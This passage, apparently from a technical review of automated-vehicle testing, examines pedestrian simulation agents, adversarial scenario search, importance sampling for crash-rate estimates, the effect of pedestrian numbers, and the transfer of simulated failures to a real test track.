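They did so separately on three sets of eight encounters. The first set contained the eight near misses from the search, the second paired random COMMOTIONS pedestrians with random TTAs, and the third used Muktadir's six-state jaywalker, also with random TTAs. A braking distance was acceptable only if every encounter in the set had a PET of at least 1.5 seconds and the car never braked harder than 2.5 metres per second squared. Among the acceptable distances, the program looked for the one that delayed the car least compared with an empty road.

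The team tested the untuned car and the three tuned ones on the same 100 encounters, which paired each COMMOTIONS person with the TTA that the search had found most dangerous:

| Car tuned on | Mean PET | Lowest PET | Encounters with sudden braking | Average time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before tuning) | 2.48 s | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Human-like near misses from the search | 4.96 s | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
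| Random human-like encounters | 5.32 s | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Jaywalker encounters | 5.52 s | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

Tuning the car on the searched near misses removed every PET below 1.5 seconds without making the car slow or jerky, while tuning on random encounters left at least one such PET. The two cars braked suddenly in 17 and 11 encounters, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

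The car tuned on the jaywalker also kept every PET above the limit, but it braked suddenly more than twice as often as the car tuned on the searched near misses. It also lost five times as much time, but this would add only 20 seconds a day for a car that met 100 pedestrians daily. The sudden braking is the more serious problem because it is uncomfortable and gives the driver behind less time to react.

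### Why the jaywalker made the car over-cautious

Every encounter in a set had to meet the limits, so the hardest one determined the braking distance. The car may only have to slow down a little for a pedestrian who keeps walking, but it has to stop for one who freezes in the lane, as the jaywalker can. Stopping from 30 km/h takes about 14 metres at the hardest braking the team allowed.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the jaywalker's exaggerated behaviour made the program choose a much larger braking distance. The car then braked for COMMOTIONS pedestrians who would have cleared the lane in time. But there were only eight encounters, so a single freeze may have decided the result, and a different eight might have produced a less cautious car.

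### How far the tuning results can be trusted

The comparison favours the car tuned on the searched near misses, because the 100 test encounters include the eight that the team used to tune it. Those eight had the lowest PETs. The tuning largely required the car to succeed on them, whereas the other two cars had not faced them before. Testing all three cars with new simulated people drawn from COMMOTIONS would be fairer.

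Any test with COMMOTIONS pedestrians also favours cars tuned on them. The car tuned on the jaywalker might do best with a real person who stops in the lane to pick up dropped keys, but the test included no pedestrian who behaved that way.

The starting times were also the most dangerous ones for the untuned car. A car that brakes earlier meets the pedestrian at a different moment, so its worst TTA may be different. Repeating the search against the tuned car would show whether near misses still occur at other starting times. Even at the old starting times, a car with a 2% chance of a near miss per encounter would have a 13% chance of completing 100 encounters without one.

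Finally, the team tuned only one setting of a simple driving system, whereas more advanced software predicts where a pedestrian will go and has many settings that affect one another. The experiment shows that a search can find usable tests inside a human-like model, but it is weaker evidence that tuning on those tests produces a better car than tuning on pedestrians drawn at random from the same model.

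### Choosing where pedestrians start

In *Generating Scenarios with Diverse Pedestrian Behaviors for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2022), Priisalu, Pirinen and colleagues search for where an encounter begins instead of when. Like Priisalu's 2023 program, theirs learns starting positions that make a collision likely even though the car and the pedestrians both try to avoid one. It works with any pedestrian model that heads for a destination, so an engineer can replace the model without redesigning the search.

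A pedestrian's starting place and starting time are partly interchangeable, because someone who starts 1.4 metres further from the road arrives about a second later. But the place also affects what the car can detect, for example if the pedestrian starts behind a parked van. The program accounts for the surroundings and for what blocks the view, which helps it avoid implausible starting points, such as the middle of a hedge.

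Priisalu and colleagues write that testing with a wide range of pedestrian behaviour ensures that the car can avoid any pedestrian it encounters. This claim is too strong because the tests cover only the behaviour in the models used. In a later doctoral thesis, *Modelling Pedestrians in Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2023), Priisalu argues that such tests should use learned pedestrian models instead of simple rules, and develops a model that includes body posture, which most work on predicting pedestrians' paths leaves out.

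### Searching inside a learned traffic model

A search can also change how road users behave after a scenario starts, while a model learned from real traffic keeps their behaviour plausible. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2022) does this for cars and trucks with a method called STRIVE.

STRIVE's traffic model represents each vehicle's next six seconds as a short list of numbers, its latent vector. A decoder turns the vectors of all the vehicles into paths, and the model estimates how likely each vector is in ordinary traffic. STRIVE starts from a recorded scene and gradually adjusts the vectors to bring some vehicle closer to the car under test, with a penalty for unlikely vectors. Most adjustments still produce believable movement, because the decoder was trained on real driving and its paths follow the mechanics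 of a vehicle. The search takes six or seven minutes for a scene with ten vehicles.

A rule-based driving program had a collision in 1.2% of the original scenes and 27.4% of the adjusted ones. STRIVE then looks for a path that would have avoided each collision and discards the scene if it finds none. It found one for 86.8% of these collisions.

Rempe and colleagues, however, reduce the realism penalty for whichever vehicle is closest to hitting the car, because the training data contained no collisions and the search struggled to produce any with a strong penalty. If that vehicle accounts for 95% of a measure of closeness, its penalty falls to 5% of the normal amount. The surrounding traffic stays ordinary, but the vehicle that causes the crash, whose realism matters most, may behave in ways that are very unlikely under the model.

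The vehicle from the search with the learned model still behaved more plausibly than one from a simpler search without it. In scenes where both methods caused a collision, its average acceleration was about half as large, and it left the drivable area in 10.8% of scenes, compared with 16.5% for the simpler search.

Tuning a car on plausible tests can also make it worse at ordinary driving. When Rempe and colleagues tuned their driving program on ordinary and dangerous scenes together, its collision rate fell from 68.6% to 51.4% in new dangerous scenes but rose from 4.6% to 6.0% in ordinary ones. They then gave the program separate settings for danger and trained a classifier to decide when to use them. The collision rate returned to 4.6% in ordinary scenes and was 54.3% in dangerous ones. The car in Wang and colleagues' experiment may likewise have been over-cautious partly because it used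 a single braking distance for every situation.

STRIVE doesn't yet cover pedestrians. Like Adv-BMT, it would need a different model of movement to do so.

### Recovering real-world rates

These searches show that a dangerous encounter can happen, but not how often it would. Importance sampling can estimate the rate. It includes dangerous conditions more often than they occur in real traffic, then gives each result a weight to correct for this:

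collision rate ≈ (1/N) Σ J(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here N is the number of runs, and J(x) is 1 if run x ends in a collision and 0 otherwise. The run's conditions have probability p(x) in real traffic and q(x) in the test.

Suppose that 1% of pedestrians are distracted, and an engineer runs 1,000 tests in which half of them are:

| | Attentive | Distracted |
|---|---|---|
| Share in real traffic (p) | 99% | 1% |
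| Share in the test (q) | 50% | 50% |
| Weight (p/q) | 1.98 | 0.02 |
| Runs | 500 | 500 |
| Collisions | 0 | 50 |
| Weighted collisions | 0 | 1 |

The estimated rate is 1 in 1,000. Without importance sampling, 1,000 runs would include about ten distracted pedestrians and an average of one collision, with a 37% chance of no collisions. The engineer would need about 50,000 runs to see 50 collisions.

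If distracted pedestrians in the example make up 3% of the population, the true rate is three times the estimate, however many tests the engineer runs. A single collision with an attentive pedestrian would have added 1.98 and almost tripled the estimate. The method is unbiased only if every condition that could lead to a collision has some chance of appearing in the test. If the engineer had tested only distracted pedestrians, the estimate would have left out every collision with an attentive one.

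*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) measures what share of the space of possible situations is dangerous for a car, which doesn't require real-world probabilities. It argues that this measure ranks highly automated cars in roughly the same order as their crash rates would. But the measure gives every situation equal weight, so it doesn't show how often a car would crash. Two cars could also have the same score even if one fails in situations a hundred times more common than those where the other fails.

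### A jaywalker in changing weather

*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) had already applied importance sampling to automated vehicles. *Transfer Importance Sampling* (Winkelmann, Vasconi and Müller, 2022) applied it to a pedestrian who walks into the road from a hidden position. The distance to the car when the pedestrian sets off comes from a published model of the gaps that young jaywalkers accept. Walking speed depends on rain, and the weather and time of day come from real records. As in the search by Wang and colleagues, the test program sets only the starting conditions.

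The car drove at about 6 metres a second in CARLA, using the open-source driving program Pylot, and hit the pedestrian in about 0.45% of cases. Ordinary random sampling needed 5,326 runs of 90 seconds each, or 133 hours, to estimate this rate with the desired precision. Importance sampling needed 1,318 runs, plus 200 to learn which conditions were dangerous.

The team also tried learning this in a two-dimensional simulator that needs less computation, after which the estimate reached the required precision in only 137 CARLA runs. That precision was misleading, because after 495 runs even the upper limit of the estimate was about 30% below the true risk. At run 1,533, the car hit a pedestrian in conditions that had looked almost safe in the two-dimensional simulator. The collision had a very large weight, so the estimate jumped.

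About 70% of the collisions in CARLA happened between 7 and 9 in the evening, when the low sun blinded the car's camera. The simulator that needs less computation could not reproduce this well. Winkelmann and colleagues suggest raising the smallest predicted collision probabilities, so that the test includes more conditions that look safe. This makes a sudden jump less likely but requires more runs.

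### Reweighting behaviour at every step

If the test also changes what a pedestrian does during the encounter, each action needs a weight, and the run's weight is the product of these. A pedestrian who acts ten times a second makes 50 choices in five seconds. If the test makes each chosen action only 20% more likely than in real life, the run's weight is 1/1.2⁵⁰, or about 1 in 9,000. Weights can then differ so much between runs that a few runs dominate the estimate.

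One solution is to change behaviour only at critical moments. Yan (2023), in *Simulating Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicles*, found that a few dangerous changes to otherwise realistic vehicle traffic sped up testing by several orders of magnitude without biasing the estimate.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach. At each critical moment, the method changes the behaviour of only the most dangerous nearby vehicle. It chooses the vehicle's action by multiplying how likely the action is in real traffic by how likely it is to cause a crash. Applied to pedestrians, this would favour plausible mistakes. Suppose stepping out without looking has a probability of 1% and leads to a crash 20% of the time, while sprinting at the car has a probability of 0.001% and leads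 to a crash 90% of the time. Their scores would be 0.2% and 0.0009%, so the test would include the careless step about 220 times as often.

*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to pedestrians and cyclists. An engineer specifies a dangerous behaviour, such as sudden jaywalking, along with its trigger and probability. The simulator adjusts these probabilities until its crashes match real accident statistics, then makes dangerous behaviour more common during testing. Sun and colleagues report that this makes estimating the crash rate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

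*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (October 2026), which reports the latest results from this University of Michigan group, uses TeraSim but tests pedestrians separately. It estimates that Autoware would crash about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver, in a test where other vehicles create the danger. The pedestrian tests don't use importance sampling. In those tests, Autoware hit the pedestrian in 79% of cases away from a crosswalk and in none at a crosswalk. The team chose the cases to cover several levels of difficulty, so 79% is not the share of jaywalkers that Autoware would hit in traffic.

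### Behaviour the model lacks

Varying the person, place and starting time can only produce behaviour that the pedestrian model already allows. A COMMOTIONS pedestrian never follows a friend into the road, so even a perfect search would not find a near miss caused by someone doing so. Models learned from recordings have a similar gap because, as Wang, Ebel and colleagues point out, the recordings contain too few rare and dangerous situations.

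Importance sampling cannot correct for this either, because it gives missing behaviour a probability of zero. Suppose that one pedestrian in 10,000 freezes in the lane and the car hits half of them. Freezing then causes one collision in every 20,000 crossings. If everything else causes one in 100,000, a model without freezing would underestimate the collision rate by a factor of six.

Researchers can add the missing behaviour by hand. In the Michigan traffic model, drivers sometimes fail to notice a nearby vehicle. The team adjusted how often these errors occur to match crash records, and the simulated traffic then had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in reality. The rates agree partly because of this adjustment, and different combinations of errors could produce the same total.

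Records of individual crashes provide more detail. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, which finds real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated road users. These road users can then make mistakes that are missing from recordings of ordinary traffic.

Most crash records involve human drivers, so they mainly contain pedestrian behaviour that human drivers fail to handle. A driver easily recognises someone carrying a mattress across the road as a pedestrian, but an automated car's software might not. Such crossings would be rare in crash records even if they were dangerous for automated cars.

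## How the number of pedestrians changes the balance

Adding pedestrians can also produce more interesting tests, even if their behaviour stays the same, because each extra pedestrian is another chance that someone steps out at the right moment. The Bristol studies tested groups of up to 20 pedestrians in 2019 and up to five in 2025. In both, random agents lost much of their relative disadvantage as the groups grew.

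### The forecast for independent pedestrians

Suppose each of n pedestrians has a probability p of producing an interesting test, and no pedestrian's success affects another's. The probability that at least one succeeds is then

1 − (1 − p)^n.

In the study by Franco-Vivo, a single random pedestrian produces an interesting test in 3.8% of runs. The probability that five of them all fail is 0.962⁵, or 82.4%, so the group should produce an interesting test in 17.6% of runs, nearly five times the single rate. This multiple is smaller for better agents, because two or more of them often succeed in the same run, which still counts as one interesting test.

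The table compares this forecast with the 2025 results. The last column shows how many independent pedestrians would produce the observed group rate.

| Agent | One pedestrian | Five, forecast | Five, observed | Equivalent number of independent pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.8% | 17.6% | 22.8% | 6.7 |
| Constrained random | 5.6% | 25.0% | 29.8% | 6.1 |
| Proximity | 11.2% | 44.8% | 38.6% | 4.1 |
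| Election | 11.2% | 44.8% | 34.0% | 3.5 |
| Q-learning | 16.0% | 58.2% | 40.2% | 2.9 |
| MPC | 14.1% | 53.2% | 37.0% | 3.0 |

Both random agents exceeded the forecast, and the other four fell short of it. The forecast inherits the sampling error of the single-pedestrian rate, and with 500 tests behind each figure, chance could easily explain the differences for the random, constrained random and proximity agents. The election agent's shortfall would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, and the shortfalls of Q-learning and MPC are far too large to be due to chance.

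One Q-learning pedestrian produced 4.2 times as many interesting tests as one random pedestrian, but five produced only 1.8 times as many as five random ones. If each pedestrian's chance of producing an interesting test had been independent of the others, the ratio would have fallen only to 3.3. However, the gap between the shares of tests that were interesting grew from 12.2 to 17.4 percentage points. Choosing Q-learning over random pedestrians therefore adds about 17 interesting tests per 100 with five pedestrians, compared with about 12 with one.

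The ranking of the better agents is much less certain when they are tested in groups. Franco-Vivo explains that proximity agents overtake MPC and election agents because proximity agents pursue interesting tests without regard for realism, but their lead over MPC is only 1.6 points, well within the margin of error. Even the 4.2-point gap between election agents and constrained random agents, which ignore the car, could be due to chance.

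### Why groups of directed pedestrians fall short

Franco-Vivo does not compare the group results with a forecast, so any explanation of the shortfall is an inference. The pedestrians may tend to succeed or fail together. If five Q-learning pedestrians always did so, the group would succeed in 16% of runs, the same rate as one pedestrian alone. The observed 40.2% lies between that and the 58.2% expected if they were fully independent. For example, if success were impossible in half of the runs and each pedestrian had an independent 32% chance in the other half, one pedestrian would still succeed in 16% of all runs, but a group of five would succeed in 42.7%, close to the observed rate.

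It is harder to say what that something is. A badly chosen trigger distance would not be enough, because if the pedestrians' starting places are independent, one may start where the rule works and another where it fails. The car cannot be the cause either, because it drives the same way in every run. The pedestrians may react to each other or get in each other's way. Q-learning agents may also learn less well in a group, where there is more to observe. Random agents ignore everyone around them, and their results are consistent with independence.

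The election agents have a more obvious handicap, because only one of them crosses. Yet their hit rate triples as pedestrians are added, whereas it would stay at 11.2% if the group had just one attempt with an 11.2% chance. The other pedestrians must therefore help, perhaps by providing a better-placed candidate or by taking over after the first one fails.

The rule for choosing the candidate may also make poor use of the group. It picks the pedestrian nearest to the car, who may be too close to step out in time. Choosing the pedestrian whose walking time best matches the car's arrival would probably lose fewer tests, while still sending only one person into the road.

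### Saturation in larger groups

In the 2019 study, groups of three pedestrians already had high hit rates. The table gives their results, with the behaviour scores from Chance's slides.

| Agent | Hit rate | Behaviour score | Ticks in a successful test | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.7% | 0.56 | 9.11 | 0.09 s |
| Constrained random | 56.0% | 0.52 | 8.83 | 0.08 s |
| Proximity | 85.5% | 0.78 | 6.79 | 0.37 s |
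| Election | 71.7% | 0.83 | 6.59 | 0.49 s |

Chance and colleagues found that random agents did much worse than directed ones in groups of fewer than ten, but that the hit rates converged in larger groups. They attribute the convergence mostly to agents saturating the test environment. Only one pedestrian has to be in the car's lane when the precondition zone reaches that spot. With 20 pedestrians wandering about, one nearly always is, even though together they occupy at most 20 of the 792 cells.

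The formula produces the same pattern. Working backwards from the rates for three pedestrians, a single random pedestrian would succeed in 16.9% of runs and a single proximity pedestrian in 47.5%. Those rates give the following forecasts:

| Number of pedestrians | Random | Proximity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 47% |
| 5 | 60% | 96% |
| 10 | 84% | Over 99% |
| 20 | 98% | Over 99% |

The random agents catch up because the proximity agents have no room left to improve. By the same calculation, one proximity pedestrian is as effective as about 3.5 random ones, close to the slides' rule of thumb of four random agents to one directed agent. A lack of room to improve does not explain why the gap narrows in the 2025 study, where even the best group of five succeeded in only 40.2% of runs.

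Among the directed agents, election agents were 2.2% ahead with one pedestrian, but proximity agents led by about 10% with two or more, and by 13.8 points with three. Chance and colleagues explain that a group of proximity agents has several attempts to enter the zone, while election allows only one. The lead must shrink in large groups, where all the rates approach 100%.

### What crowding does to realism

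Twenty pedestrians on two 99-metre pavements is about one every 10 metres, which is ordinary in a town, but random agents make the scene unrealistic because they drift off the pavement. A larger group therefore puts more of them in the road at any moment, most of them far from any useful position. In the 2019 study, the random agents' behaviour scores fell as groups grew and also varied more from test to test. Directed agents stay on the pavement until they have a reason to cross, and their scores stayed much higher.

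The scores in the slides give a rough estimate of how long the pedestrians spent in the road. If 0.56 means 56 points, and the group receives the 100-point reward once and loses one point per tick as a whole, three random pedestrians spent a combined seven seconds in the road per successful test. The constrained random group spent about eight, the proximity group three and the election group two. If each pedestrian lost points separately, the proximity group would have spent only a third of a second in the road, less than the one tick that a success requires, so a shared penalty is more likely.

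Proximity agents look artificial in a different way, because everyone within range starts crossing at once. The behaviour score barely reflects this. Three people in the road for one second lose as many points as one person there for three seconds, although only the group appears to rush at the car together. That may be why Chance and colleagues found no significant difference in score between proximity and election agents, even in large groups, but still judged the election agents more realistic. Election agents are also unrealistic in one respect, because they never follow a companion across the road.

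The study combines hit rate and realism into one score, but its published scores for three pedestrians are unreliable. The peer-reviewed version by Chance and colleagues (2020) repeats an apparent misprint, a score of 1.470 for election agents, although its chart of these scores runs only from 0 to 1. Scores recalculated from the slides nearly match the published ones for the two random agents, but the score for proximity agents is about a quarter higher than published.

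The trend in the combined scores is more useful than the individual values. With one pedestrian, directed agents scored more than twice as high as random ones. Their lead shrank quickly as groups grew, then settled at around 12%. Since the hit rates converge in large groups, most of the remaining gap presumably comes from behaviour. Constrained random agents beat purely random ones only in groups of fewer than four, so Chance and colleagues doubt that the constrained agents are worth programming for larger groups.

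### Whether the realism gap widens

Franco-Vivo reports that the difference in realism between directed and random agents increases with the number of pedestrians. The gap in average score between random and MPC agents grows from 3.7 with one pedestrian to 16.9 with five (all scores are in units of 10,000 points). Random agents drop from −4.23 to −20.61, while MPC agents drop only from −0.57 to −3.71.

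However, the group scores look like sums over the pedestrians. A random agent ignores the others, so it should behave much the same in a group as alone. Dividing the group's score by five gives −4.12, almost the same as the single pedestrian's −4.23. If the published score were already an average per pedestrian, the presence of four others would have made each random agent about five times less natural, even though it ignores them. The next table gives all the group scores divided by five.

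| Agent | Score with one pedestrian (× 10⁴) | Score per pedestrian in a group of five (× 10⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −4.23 | −4.12 |
| Constrained random | −6.01 | −5.34 |
| Proximity | −2.99 | −1.65 |
| Election | −2.99 | −1.25 |
| Q-learning | −0.63 | −0.91 |
| MPC | −0.57 | −0.74 |

Per pedestrian, the gap between random and MPC agents shrinks slightly, from 3.7 to 3.4, and the gap between random and Q-learning agents also shrinks. The total gaps for these agents widen only because there are more pedestrians to add up. By contrast, the rule-based agents' advantage over the random agent grows per pedestrian, doubling from 1.2 to 2.5 for the proximity agent and rising to 2.9 for the election agent.

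The rule-based agents probably improve in part because tests with five pedestrians end sooner, so those who stepped out at the wrong moment spend less time accumulating penalties. Election also keeps most of the group on the pavement. Q-learning and MPC may decline because a group can presumably earn the reward for success only once per test. A lone Q-learning pedestrian earns it in 16% of tests, while a group of five earns it in 40.2%, or about 8% per pedestrian. If this explanation is right, the decline is not evidence that they walk less naturally.

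Summing unrealistic behaviour over all pedestrians can be the right measure for some purposes, because a driving program has to respond to the whole street at once, and five people wandering in the road make a stranger scene than one. But a larger total does not mean that any individual pedestrian has become less realistic.

### The reversal in situation coverage

With few pedestrians, the more capable agents generated fewer different situations than the simpler ones. But with five pedestrians, Franco-Vivo found that Q-learning and MPC agents covered more situations than the simpler agents.

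The proposed explanation depends on the rule that a test stops once it becomes interesting. Capable agents lose more of their running time to early stops, but this disadvantage should fade in groups of five, where hit rates are closer together. The explanation fits the comparison with proximity agents, over which Q-learning's lead falls from 4.8 percentage points with one pedestrian to 1.6 with five.

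Early stopping does not explain why Q-learning's lead over random agents grows from 12.2 points with one pedestrian to 17.4 with five. If each success halved the length of a test, Q-learning would lose 8% of its running time with one pedestrian, and the random agent would lose 2%. With five pedestrians, they would lose 20% and 11%, so early stopping would put Q-learning at a greater disadvantage in the larger group.

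The number of possible combinations may explain more. If each pedestrian tends to be in one of three states, such as waiting, crossing or turning back, five pedestrians can form 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and with four states each they can form 1,024. Slightly more varied individual behaviour therefore produces many more combinations in a group, which would favour Q-learning and MPC agents over proximity agents that all cross in the same way. As with the other coverage results, this advantage would reflect variety more than realism.

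### The cost of an interesting test

An agent's processor time per interesting test is its processor time per test divided by its hit rate. The first two columns of figures below give this for the 2025 study, assuming that its published times are per test. The last two give the time needed to collect 100 interesting tests in a detailed simulator where each run takes one minute.

| Agent | Processor time, one pedestrian | Processor time, five | Simulator time, one pedestrian | Simulator time, five |
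|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18.9 ms | 35.8 ms | 43.9 hours | 7.3 hours |
| Constrained random | 12.7 ms | 26.6 ms | 29.8 hours | 5.6 hours |
| Proximity | 25.2 ms | 27.0 ms | 14.9 hours | 4.3 hours |
| Election | 25.2 ms | 32.1 ms | 14.9 hours | 4.9 hours |
| Q-learning | 31.2 ms | 33.1 ms | 10.4 hours | 4.1 hours |
| MPC | 73.1 ms | 66.4 ms | 11.8 hours | 4.5 hours |

With one pedestrian, random agents use little enough processor time to make up for their low hit rate. With five, they use slightly more processor time per interesting test than Q-learning agents. MPC agents use the most in both cases, almost four times as much as random agents with one pedestrian and less than twice as much with five.

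Random agents lose their advantage because their time per test rises from 0.7 to 8.2 milliseconds when the number of pedestrians increases from one to five. For every agent except MPC, the four extra pedestrians add between 7.2 and 8.3 milliseconds. Most of this is probably the time that simulator needs to run more pedestrians, however they make decisions. Another simulator could have much lower overheads, which would make random groups fast to run again.

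In a detailed simulator, none of these computing times matters much. Five MPC pedestrians use about 25 milliseconds of a one-minute run. The total time depends on the number of runs, and adding pedestrians saves slightly more time than improving them. Replacing a single random pedestrian with a Q-learning one cuts the total from 43.9 hours to 10.4, while adding four more random ones cuts it to 7.3. Doing both cuts it to 4.1. The comparison assumes that a run with five pedestrians takes no longer than a run with one, although extra pedestrians add work for the simulator and for the driving software that tracks them.

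Directed agents also finish their successful tests sooner. In the 2019 study, they saved about one simulation tick with a single pedestrian and 1.85 with 20. The saving was larger at intermediate numbers, at 2.3 ticks for proximity agents and 2.5 for election agents in groups of three. Chance notes in the slides that fewer ticks may matter when the simulation takes a lot of computation.

These figures cover only successful tests, so they greatly understate the saving. A failed run lasts eleven ticks, until the car reaches the end of the road. Three random pedestrians fail 1.34 times for every success, so finding each successful test takes about 24 ticks, including the failed runs. Constrained random agents take 17, election agents 11 and proximity agents 9. The Q-learning agent in Chance's slides takes about 8, even though its successful tests are slightly longer than the proximity agent's.

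### Several pedestrians in richer simulators

In the Bristol tests, adding pedestrians mainly adds chances for one to enter the precondition zone. The test ends when the first one does, so the car never has to avoid a second person at the same time. The car also never slows down. Software that responds to people would brake for a random walker far ahead, which would change when the car reaches every other pedestrian. A road full of wandering people might then keep the car moving slowly and produce few difficult encounters, even though hit rates in the 2019 study were near 100%.

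More detailed studies often include many road users but rarely isolate the effect of how many there are. *SCENORITA* (Huai, Almanee and colleagues, 2023) tested Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving program, with 10 to 30 cars, bicycles and pedestrians per scenario. Its search could change every road user's type, size, speed and route, within limits meant to keep their behaviour legal and give the Apollo car time to react. It found 1,146 distinct violations, compared with 7 and 37 for two rival tools that used one to four road users.

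The number of road users is only one possible reason for that difference. The new tool also generated five to eight times as many scenarios in the same time. It checked for speeding, unsafe lane changes, fast acceleration and hard braking, which the other tools did not. To measure the effect of crowding, Huai and colleagues would need to run the same search with different numbers of road users, for example two and 20, and count the same kinds of violation.

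Aryan and colleagues used 12 pedestrians in every run, compared with at most three in an earlier study of learned driving at junctions. They kept that number fixed and varied the share of crossings away from a crosswalk:

| Share of jaywalking | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|
| 0% | 15% |
| 5% | 15% |
| 13% | 16% |
| 30% | 18% |
| 50% | 28% |

If each jaywalker added the same risk, the three-point rise in the collision rate between a 0% and a 30% share of jaywalkers would imply a rate of about 20% at a 50% share. The observed rate was 28%, which suggests that the car can handle an occasional unexpected pedestrian but does disproportionately worse when there are many. Treating pedestrians as independent attempts would miss such an effect. The team leaves tests at different densities to future work.

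Their simulator also weakens the argument that the agents' own computing time hardly matters. It runs 512 copies of a simple two-dimensional town on one graphics card and completes about 558,000 steps a second during training. A run has at most 500 steps, so this is more than 1,100 runs a second, or less than a millisecond per run. At that speed, a pedestrian that spends 10 milliseconds planning its moves would account for nearly all of the computing time.

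Pedestrians or other road users can also cooperate on purpose. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) compared testing agents that coordinate through a shared record with agents that do not. On a highway, coordination raised the number of failures per 100 scenarios from 14 to 52. At a roundabout, the number was 52 with coordination and 58 without. This resembles the Bristol result, where directing the agents helped most when undirected agents seldom succeeded. However, two road layouts are too few to establish that pattern, and neither is a pedestrian crossing.

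Adding pedestrians could help most when they behave like real people, because each one then has only a small chance of a near miss, and the chance of at least one near miss per run rises almost in proportion to the number of pedestrians. If one crossing in 1,000 leads to a near miss, ten independent pedestrians would produce at least one in about 1% of runs. At a minute per run, collecting 100 near misses would take about one week (10,000 runs) instead of ten (100,000 runs), without making the pedestrians less realistic.

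That forecast is probably too optimistic for a car that responds, because braking for one pedestrian makes the crossing safer for anyone nearby. To find out how far the gain holds, an engineer would have to vary the number of human-like pedestrians in front of software that brakes, and let each run continue after the first encounter. Increasing vehicle traffic would not replace this test. When Wang, Ebel and colleagues did that, their pedestrian crossed successfully less often and had more collisions, but it was still the only pedestrian making the decision.

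## Whether dangerous cases found in simulation carry over to real vehicles

A collision in a simulator is useful to a developer only if it points to something that could go wrong with a real car. Suppose a simulated pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van and the car hits them. There are four reasons why this might not happen on a real street:

- The pedestrian's behaviour is wrong. A real person would have looked round the van first.
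- The sensors are wrong. The simulated camera or lidar (a laser scanner) shows the pedestrian less clearly than a real one would.
- The vehicle's motion is wrong. The real car brakes harder or turns less sharply.
- The timing is wrong. The driving software receives its data earlier or later than it would on the car's own computer.

The choice of pedestrian agent affects only one of the four errors, the one in pedestrian behaviour, but all four can have effects of similar size. At 30 km/h, a 0.1-second delay in braking adds 0.8 metres to the stopping distance, as does braking at 6 instead of 7 metres per second squared. A pedestrian who sets off half a second later is 0.7 metres further back. Any of these differences could turn a collision into a near miss, so one can't tell from the outcome alone which error was responsible.

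The same errors can hide real dangers. In the study by Winkelmann and colleagues, for instance, a two-dimensional simulator largely missed the collisions that low evening sun caused in CARLA.

Engineers can separate the pedestrian's behaviour from the other causes by testing a real car on a track with a dummy that repeats the simulated pedestrian's movements. If the car avoids the dummy, the result must differ from the simulation because of the sensors, the vehicle's motion or the timing. If the car hits the dummy, it has a real weakness, but the engineers still don't know whether people behave like that.

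### Replaying simulated encounters on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) reported an early experiment of this kind in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They used a Lincoln car running Baidu's Apollo software at a test site in California. They also scanned the site's streets and rebuilt them in the LGSVL simulator, so that the same software could drive through the same junction in simulation and at the real site.

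The car turns right and meets a pedestrian who walks into the road at 1 metre a second, stops for a while and then walks on. A search program varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping and how long they stopped. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the centre and the side is 0.95 metres from it, so this limit leaves a gap of 0.4 metres in front of the car but about 1.5 metres beside it. A run could therefore count as unsafe without being a near collision.

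About 2% of the 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. The team chose seven cases and ran them 23 times on the track:

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but similar to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, and similar only to other safe cases | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The track results matched the simulation in 62.5% of the runs predicted to be unsafe and 93.3% of those predicted to be safe. In one of the unsafe runs, the car braked, crept forward several times while the dummy stood in the road, and then hit it.

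If all 23 runs were independent, chance would produce such a clear difference less than 1% of the time. But the eight runs repeat only two unsafe cases, so they provide little evidence of how often other simulated failures would carry over.

The simulator helped the team use its track time well. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half-day for about 25 runs. If they had picked cases at random and the real car had failed as rarely as the simulated one, they could have expected about one unsafe run every two days.

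The 93.3% rate could still leave many failures undetected, because far more cases were safe in simulation than unsafe. If the same rates applied to all 1,294 cases, the real car would fail in about 16 of the 26 that were unsafe in simulation and in about 85 of the 1,268 that were safe. The estimate of 85 is probably too high, since the one unexpected failure came from a case that the team had chosen for its similarity to unsafe ones. But even if only 1% of the safe cases failed, the simulator would have missed about 13 failures.

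### Why the track and the simulator disagreed

Repeating a case on the track could give very different results. In one case that was safe in simulation, the smallest distance between car and dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five track runs. In another, it was 5.85 metres in the simulator but 1.94 metres in one track run.

Part of the variation came from the test equipment. The platform that pulled the dummy couldn't start automatically, so someone started it by hand when a countdown ended. A timing error of a third of a second moves the dummy by about 0.3 metres, and one of the two unsafe cases had broken the limit by only 0.27 metres in simulation. Fremont and colleagues also list errors in the car's starting position, imperfect models of how the car and dummy move, simulated lidar with too few points, and the different computers that ran Apollo.

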